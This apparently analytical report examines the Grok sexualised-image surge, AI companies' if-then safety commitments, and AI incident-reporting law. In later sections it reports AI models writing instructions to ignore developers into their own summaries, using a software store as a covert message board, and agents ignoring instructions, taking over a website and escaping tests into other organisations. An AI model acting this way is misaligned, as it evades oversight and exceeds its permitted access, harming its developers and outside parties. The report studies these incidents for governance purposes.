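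Comparing counts from different sources can give a false doubling time. Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* reports that Reuters found 102 attempts to undress people in ten minutes at midday on 2 January, or about 600 an hour. Oh counted 6,700 images an hour three or four days later. The apparent daily doubling is very weak evidence of actual growth between those dates, because Reuters reviewed public requests and said it could not determine the full scale, while Oh analysed the images themselves.

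It is harder to judge whether the surge would have faded by itself, because X intervened after nine days. Many people may have joined in only for the novelty. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot on X, found that 76.8% of users made only one request. If most people who copied the bikini trend also stopped after one or two images, the trend would have continued only if new people kept joining.

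The demand for sexualised images is more persistent than the public trend. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines a forum where people ask others to make sexual images, and finds that posts rose after the United States passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing such images without consent. The evidence for an increase is weak (p = 0.10), but it doesn't suggest that demand fell. A provider that waited for the public trend to pass could still have faced a smaller but permanent problem.

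### Spread by imitation

Each new case of viral misuse depends on a person deciding to copy an example, whereas a worm spreads by infecting machines. The reproduction number is the number of people who see an image multiplied by the share of them who make one because of it. Both factors can change within hours. *Asking Grok* finds that the Grok account's replies usually reach small audiences, so an ordinary image may have inspired few copies. Musk's post showed the idea to an enormous audience at once, so it was more like the contaminated source in a common-source outbreak.

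This makes the reproduction number a poor guide to the next day's volume, since one prominent post can undo days of slow decline. Spread by copying also allows a form of containment that is unavailable for worms. If X had shown each image only to the person who requested it, fewer people would have seen examples to copy. The images would still have existed, though, and users could have posted them by hand.

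The 20,000 images in the AI Forensics sample came from 8,500 users, fewer than three each on average. By contrast, 12 accounts uploaded all the malicious skills that one report counted on ClawHub. Closing Grok users' accounts one by one would have been slow, and most new images would have come from users with no record of abuse.

xAI had two advantages that the operator of a network with a worm lacks. It processed every request, so its own reporting fraction could have been close to 100%, and it could stop every user at once by changing what Grok would produce. The change had a clear effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* finds that the share it was tracking had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January.

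But X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found even more explicit images. Clubic reported in *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) that in June dozens of sexual deepfakes were still available on the website and guides to avoiding the restrictions were circulating publicly. A change to one service can end a public surge there, but to end the misuse, the provider has to make that change wherever people can reach the model.

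### Which indicator would have fired first

Suppose xAI had set a trigger at three times the normal number of images, or about 4,300 an hour, for three hours in a row. It would have fired on 31 December if the surge began with a jump, or on 2 January if volume grew steadily by 52% a day. Hourly volume is simple to measure, but a popular new tool can triple it without any abuse, so when the trigger fires, xAI should quickly check the images before restricting the service.

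The share of flagged images is a more specific signal. xAI could have had a classifier check 200 random images an hour and sound an alarm if it flagged at least 20, or 10%. If 2% of images were normally flagged, each check would flag four on average and would almost never flag 20 by chance. AI Forensics found an average of 53% for the period up to 1 January, so the share must have been at least that high on at least one day in that period. If AI Forensics' sample was representative, this trigger would have fired by 1 January at the latest. It would probably not have fired before 31 December, because a few hundred requests were only about 1% of a normal day's images.

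A count of suspicious requests could have been the earliest trigger. Bouchaud found that words such as "bikini", "remove" and "clothing" were common in the requests, and a filter could have counted replies to other people's photos that contained these words. A trigger set at 100 such requests in total would have fired by 30 December, before Musk's post. Some of those requests would have been harmless, but refusing to undress strangers, like blocking port 1434 against Slammer, does little damage if the alarm is false. The refusal could also be permanent, which would remove the need for a trigger. ChatGPT refused a similar request when Bloomberg tested it.

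User reports would have been the slowest of these signals, and X's handling made them slower. A 23-year-old student found altered images of herself on New Year's Day. She and her friends reported them but never got an answer. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X replied that it broke no rules. Deepfake Watch describes the same reply to an Indian woman, and Fortune (2026) reports that many other victims heard nothing. A trigger based on reports that moderators upheld might never have fired. The number of reports received would have been a better indicator, because it doesn't depend on moderators recognising a new kind of abuse.

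### How much harm earlier action would have prevented

The estimates below show how many of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women X could have prevented by ending all editing of real people's photos earlier than 8 January. They assume that the share of images that were sexualised stayed constant and that nobody moved to Grok's website or app. The first set treats the surge as an immediate jump to a constant volume, and the second treats it as steady growth.

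| Editing ends at the close of | Prevented, constant volume | Prevented, growth of 52% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1.4 million (78%) | 1.7 million (97%) |
| 3 January | 1.0 million (56%) | 1.6 million (90%) |
| 5 January | 0.6 million (33%) | 1.3 million (73%) |

The lower figures are safer to use because a jump fits the evidence better. If xAI had needed 24 hours to react to an alarm on 31 December, it would still have prevented about three quarters of the images. The Center estimates that Grok also made about 2,100 sexualised images of children a day, so acting five days earlier would have prevented more than 10,000 of those. The benefit would have been smaller if many users had switched to the app.

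The threshold formula doesn't work for a jump, because it relies on a period of growth in which to react. After a jump, the harm done before the response takes effect is the hourly rate multiplied by the reaction time, however low the threshold. At 8,300 images an hour, xAI would have had to react within about 70 minutes to keep the total below 10,000, which few organisations can do on New Year's Eve. A staged launch would have helped more. If only 1% of users had received the editing tool at first, the same behaviour would have produced about 2,000 images a day, and a team that took a day to react could have kept the total well below 10,000.

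### Whether the delay was a choice

The companies' public statements differed. xAI answered Reuters' questions about sexualised images of children with "Legacy Media Lies." *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that it was urgently fixing them. The account is a chatbot, so its posts are weak evidence of what the company was doing. It often apologised to victims and promised to remove images that then stayed online. Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. When X announced the second restriction, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

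Punishing users may deter some of them, but it happens after the image has been made. It also depends on a moderation system that was telling victims there had been no violation.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle argues that detection was never the main problem and that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". None of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. X also had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product, without mentioning the images, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's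 history.

A small team working over a holiday might have needed several days to build a reliable filter for photos of real people. That could explain why the second restriction took two weeks, but not why X took eight days from Musk's post to impose the first, since limiting a feature to paying users requires no new way of recognising abuse. The press had been asking about the images since at least 2 January. The evidence supports Vergnolle's view that the companies knew enough to act earlier, though it doesn't prove why they waited. A better indicator would have made little difference unless somebody had the authority and a duty to act on it.

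### Legal outcomes by December 2026

The British investigation had produced no decision almost eleven months after it opened. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction in the case, which left X as the target. Later that month, Ofcom announced that it would test X and Grok using its own accounts. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding. In another British case, the member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

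The European Commission had also not reached a decision in its investigation by the start of December, when an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the ones they already have.

In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, in November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Minnesota banned AI nudify apps from 1 August, and xAI failed to block the law (TechSpot, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*). Women whose images Grok had altered have proposed a class action, which a federal judge in California refused to pause or move to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

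In one of the newest lawsuits, the writer Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that after she reported sexualised images of herself around 2 January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) notes that the claims are unproven. If they are true, a victim who checked whether her report had worked would have believed the images were gone.

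## If-then commitments by AI companies

An if-then commitment is a company's published promise that if an AI model shows a stated capability or risk, stated safeguards or a pause will follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies of this kind. These policies resemble response triggers, but most of their thresholds concern what a model can do in tests before release, not harm that is already spreading.

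### The condition, the safeguard and the reason to promise early

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a "tripwire" capability. In Karnofsky's main example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A developer that can't meet these requirements should not release the model or keep it.

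People who expect the triggering capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can agree on the same if-then commitment, because the doubters expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Committing early also helps testers know what to look for and gives the company time to hire staff and build safeguards.

Nobody can test the tripwire directly by asking novices to build a weapon, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, which would require safeguards once tests show that a model is near the tripwire.

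The size of the buffer needed depends on how fast AI progresses, just as the threshold for responding to an outbreak depends on its doubling time. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in effective scale (computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency). If effective scale grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate in the company's current policy, that buffer gives almost ten months to prepare safeguards, or about five if progress is twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

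### Cyberattack and self-replication in the three policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None covers cyberattack or self-replication. The first version, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the capability level first chosen did not justify the stricter safeguards.

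OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches the "High" level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Self-replication is only a "research category", and the listed response is to turn it into a category that OpenAI tracks.

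Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, say the framework covers cyberattack and count Google DeepMind among the companies that have committed to reducing catastrophic cyber risks. The company says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated since). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, welcomes that addition but finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

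### What Anthropic removed and added in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy promised safeguards that would reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

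Anthropic's recommendations can differ considerably from its own plans. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, it recommends making a strong argument that even such a team could not misuse or steal the model. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the threat. Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. It publishes safety goals instead, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

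Anthropic still promises to delay development of a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead of all competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic has not matched them. In April the company added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

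The rewrite also introduced risk reports, due every three to six months, and outside review of some of them. According to Anthropic (2026), the April revisions let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request these reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic narrowed the required readership of the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

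### What happened when a model reached the Critical level

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattack had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It later published updates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and, on the day of release, *Safety overview* (2026).

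| Date | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | could not rule out the Critical level; paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned training run on hold; announced a revision of its framework |
| 28 August | restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
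| 3 September | released GPT-6 Astra broadly |

OpenAI went from its first warning to a broad release in 27 days. It never stopped all work on Astra, although its framework called for a halt until Critical safeguards had been specified. OpenAI could reply that the work it continued met strict new controls, and that the framework allows development and release once safeguards reduce the risk enough. But OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still planning that update, so it had set the threshold before settling how to respond when a model reached it.

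The threshold did not cause all of the delays. OpenAI began the two-week training pause in response to the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI's stricter controls changed the released model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These percentages do not measure how much misuse will follow if a successful trick spreads from user to user.

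### Capability triggers and incident triggers

A capability trigger can give a company weeks or months to act, and it can keep a dangerous model from reaching users. No incident trigger could do as much against a worm that infects its targets in seconds. But a capability test's result doesn't change as an incident grows. The test also does nothing about another company's model or a stolen copy, and it covers only the capabilities on its list. The surge of sexualised images made with Grok, for example, involved no capability that companies' if-then commitments track.

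The policies have some elements of an incident trigger. Karnofsky quotes an early promise by Anthropic to set "maximum jailbreak response times". A jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, so this would limit how long the company could take to respond to one form of viral misuse. The July 2026 policy recommends detecting and acting on violations "quickly", but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes an incident response plan. Staff learn of possible incidents from automated monitoring, users, regulators or the press, then assess their severity and contain them. The published description gives no numerical threshold for starting containment.

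OpenAI's August announcement contains a much more complete trigger. Automated monitors examine what models do during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that something is wrong. The rule specifies an indicator, a threshold of one serious alert, an action and the people responsible.

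Stopping the model takes far less time than deciding to stop it. By November, OpenAI could halt a model's output in research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If both 30-minute periods run to their limit, the total reaction time is about an hour, and the stop accounts for 1% of it. In that hour, cases that double every eight and a half hours, as malicious versions did in the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, would grow by less than 10%, while cases that double every 40 minutes would almost triple. If monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, OpenAI's systems stop the work automatically, without waiting for a human decision.

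These measures mainly protect OpenAI's own research systems. The company also monitors released versions of Astra and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. But counting how many customers' agents have received the same instructions would reveal an agent worm earlier than stopping suspicious tasks one at a time.

Some of OpenAI's incidents involved behaviour that could help instructions persist or spread. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that an unreleased model of the Astra family kept summaries of its own work and wrote instructions in them to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another case, models in separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board. A test of hacking ability would not have revealed either behaviour.

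OpenAI now promises to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days of classifying them as ready for disclosure, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. These disclosures could help other companies correct similar weaknesses, but they would come too late to warn of a worm, which could double more than 20 times in six business days even at Shai-Hulud's pace.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

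Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it concerns a rate of growth. It would be met if AI models replaced all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI. In that case, it must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase and that progress will accelerate further.

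Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective scale previously grew ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold a year. Doubling each researcher's output might not be enough, because research may also depend on other things, such as computing power.

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had published an assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR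 said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

METR's estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic had already observed the required doubling, because progress on well-specified tasks may be faster than progress overall, and the policy requires a comparison with a period when AI contributed little. But the estimate is close enough to the required doubling that the distinction between observed and expected progress seems less important than Anthropic's filing suggests, especially since either is sufficient under the policy.

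Letting a trigger fire on a forecast saves time when progress is fastest, because the company doesn't have to wait until it observes a doubled rate. At the policy's illustrative rates, effective scale grows 1.7-fold during a three-month delay at the normal pace and threefold at the doubled pace. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects, so the company largely controls when the trigger fires.

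Anthropic was still changing even the definition of the threshold in July, four months before the announcement. It specified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant or slowing. Its reason was that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. The company admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

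Meeting the threshold leads mainly to more scrutiny and does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic's plan at this level includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and published risk reports. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Its promises to delay development apply only if it is also in one of the two competitive situations described in the policy.

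### Who should decide that a trigger has fired

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the risk assessments and decide what happens next. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before a broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. At all three companies, the decision-makers work for an organisation that would lose money from a delay.

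Anthropic itself recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. METR's work shows how useful an outside judge can be, since it identified an understatement that Anthropic's internal process had let through. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. Readers of the published assessment therefore had to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of that evidence. A regulator could be given confidential access, but it would need staff who understood the material.

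Outside review suits capability triggers better than incident triggers. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days. That wait may be acceptable for a model still in testing, but not for a harm that doubles in hours. For incidents, outside reviewers can check the threshold beforehand and the records afterwards.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the choice of judge. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. OpenAI likewise tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. Rules that treat unresolved doubt as a crossed threshold leave less room for wishful thinking, but they cause more false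 alarms.

### Setting a threshold from expected damage

A company still has to decide which capability is dangerous enough to need a threshold. Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, address this by estimating how much damage computer worms would do if AI made them easier to create. They consider worms that destroy, encrypt or corrupt data, and use two attacks from 2017 as precedents. WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage before an accidental kill switch in its code stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya caused roughly $10 billion, although its creators designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. The researchers estimate that worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion.

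Both worms used "elite exploits", which spread without any user action, give the attacker extensive control and work against widely used software. The US National Security Agency had developed these exploits, the Shadow Brokers group leaked them in April 2017, and attackers used them in both worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti infer that developing such an exploit is the main technical obstacle, because the other steps are much easier.

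The researchers define a condition called "Elite Exploit Uplift", which is met if access to the best AI models enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. They then surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. Respondents estimated the damage from worms both if AI did not improve further and if the condition was met. By default, respondents assumed that anyone could download the models and use them without safeguards.

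Two sets of direct estimates suggest that meeting the condition would raise the risk three- to fivefold. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. In a separate model, which combined attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, the additional expected cost of the first major worm was about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

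A company or regulator could turn such an estimate into a threshold by comparing it with the cost of acting. If the extra risk is spread evenly over the year, a four-month delay that eliminated it during that time would prevent about $0.3 billion to $3.3 billion in expected damage. A safeguard that halved the extra risk for a year would prevent $0.5 billion to $5 billion. The threshold belongs at the capability level where the expected damage prevented begins to exceed the cost of the safeguard or delay.

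The range is wide, the survey was small, and respondents disagreed strongly about how capable and willing attackers are. Halstead and Righetti present their results as orders of magnitude, but the estimates are precise enough to show a gap in existing policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By that definition, neither 2017 worm caused severe economic harm, and neither would a similar worm that caused $100 billion in damage. The company's framework for legal compliance uses a threshold of $1 billion, which NotPetya would clearly exceed.

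The forecasts also show why postponing a threshold is risky. The median expert expected the condition to be met in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which wrote exploits far better than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative and find it hard to rule out that a model of this level, released openly without safeguards, would already meet the condition.

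The study's median estimates of the risk were lower when respondents assumed that companies would keep models behind their safeguards or give defenders access four months before an open release, but respondents disagreed about how much lower. Some doubted that four months would be enough for defenders to prepare. The 2017 leak showed that a developer can no longer withhold an exploit once attackers have it. Defenders then have to contain the attacks themselves, and they can't count on an accidental kill switch.

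### Whether voluntary promises survive competition

Critics can point to the policies themselves as evidence that companies rewrite voluntary promises when these become burdensome. Anthropic explicitly cited competitors' behaviour when it gave up its unilateral commitment. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each exception may be reasonable on its own, but a company is most likely to invoke one when its model is near a threshold and a rival is close behind.

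The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes this criticism further. It proposes that companies act as if they had written their commitments years ago. In 2020, a company might have promised to pause if an AI model behaved deceptively, and models have since done so. Companies are indeed tempted to loosen a threshold as they approach it, but a threshold set early can also be wrong. Anthropic abandoned its original self-replication threshold after concluding that it was too low, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

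Karnofsky replies that voluntary commitments let companies test rules that regulators can later enforce. This has partly happened, since California and New York now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Publication is useful even without a penalty because it lets outsiders check a company's commitments. Anthropic's record of changes lets anyone see which promises it dropped, and METR could compare the company's report with a public definition.

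The evidence supports a limited version of this reply. Published commitments made OpenAI examine Astra against a stated threshold and explain its decisions, but they did not produce the full halt that its framework described. A law that requires a company to follow its own policy doesn't stop the company from weakening the policy first. Writing the threshold into the law would remove that option, but a regulator could enforce a 30-minute limit much more easily than a threshold that depends on what a company expects.

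## Reporting deadlines and emergency powers in law

The main rules in the European Union, California and New York give companies at least 24 hours to report an AI incident, and most deadlines are much longer. These deadlines apply only to informing an authority, not to stopping the harm. They still matter for a harm that copies itself, because an authority can't warn other companies or order a shutdown until it knows about the incident.

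### What companies must report, and when

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers, schools or police use to make decisions about people. The company that provides the system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first to avoid delay.

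Besides disruption of critical infrastructure, serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidance on these reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the definition of a widespread infringement, which includes unlawful acts "likely to harm" the collective interests of individuals. The two-day limit can therefore apply before anyone has confirmed harm. Neither definition includes how fast an incident is growing.

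Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to their own safety laws. An image tool like Grok's or a personal agent like OpenClaw doesn't clearly belong to either group, so Article 73 may not cover some of the harms most likely to spread.

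For sexualised images, the Omnibus introduced a ban instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers tools designed to undress people, as well as systems that let users foreseeably and repeatably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. A provider can break this rule before any surge begins, so regulators don't have to wait for a count of victims before enforcing it.

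Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Companies that haven't signed the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

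California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and within 15 days of discovery otherwise. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

### The deadlines in doublings

Whether a reporting deadline is short enough depends on how quickly the harm doubles. The table shows how much a harm could grow if a company used all the time allowed.

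| Rule | Time limit | Doublings, if cases double every six hours | Growth, if cases double every three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, most serious incidents | 15 days | 60 | 32-fold |
| Article 73, death | 10 days | 40 | 10-fold |
| Article 73, widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | 2 days | 8 | 1.6-fold |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 20 | 3.2-fold |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 8 | 1.6-fold |
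| SB 53, most incidents | 15 days | 60 | 32-fold |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 4 | 1.3-fold |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 12 | 2-fold |

Sixty doublings is a theoretical figure, because a harm that doubled every six hours would run out of targets long before the 15 days ended. Starting from one case, its cases would outnumber the world's population in just over eight days. In the first Shai-Hulud wave, the last recorded package appeared 41 hours after the first, so even a report made at the two-day limit could have arrived after the wave had ended.

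Article 73 also gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report, so up to 22 days can pass between the provider becoming aware of an incident and the authority acting. Suppose the aim is to keep a harm that doubles every three days below 10,000 cases, and monitoring detects 5% of cases. Cases multiply 161-fold in 22 days, so the provider would have to recognise the incident at 62 true cases, or about three observed ones. With the two-day limit, the total delay is nine days and the threshold is 1,250 true cases, or about 62 observed. If cases double every six hours, they double 36 times in nine days, and no threshold would be low enough. For fast harms, the provider therefore has to contain the incident itself and report it at the same time or afterwards.

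Article 73 could slow the response to an incident. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule concerns investigations, so switching off access should be allowed, but it may be unclear whether an engineer can rewrite a filter to find out how an attack works. A provider can avoid the problem by preserving a copy of the affected version and sending an incomplete first report within minutes.

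### The first cases under the EU rules

In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but neither disclosed when, so outsiders can't tell whether "without undue delay" meant days or months. Hennis notes that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

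It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because the site was a dormant wiki, nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Hennis suggests that the Code made filing easier, because its signatories recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Yet OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports this omission and also finds the law unclear about how severe an incident must be. In such cases, the company effectively decides whether the reporting trigger has been met.

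Enforcement has been slower than any of the reporting deadlines. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations, including Hugging Face. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

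The companies may have a defence, because the amended Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Stanciuc's report mentions a possible counter-argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption applied, a worm that escaped from an AI laboratory could infect thousands of outside machines without triggering a duty to report under the Act.

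Under the Code, companies should track more than they have to report. Hennis points to three measures that cover near misses. One requires a company to reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. The Code also suggests watching public forums for unusual patterns of use, which might have revealed the agents on the wiki. But a company that records a near miss doesn't have to warn anyone else, so the same weakness can remain unfixed at a competitor.

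### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether reporting criteria would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They first designed a framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response, with eight criteria that an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
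3. Does it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of control by the developer? If so, escalate immediately, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other incidents in a set period? If so, assess them as a group.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, at one of the top two of five severity levels?
6. Does containing it require cooperation between countries?
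7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

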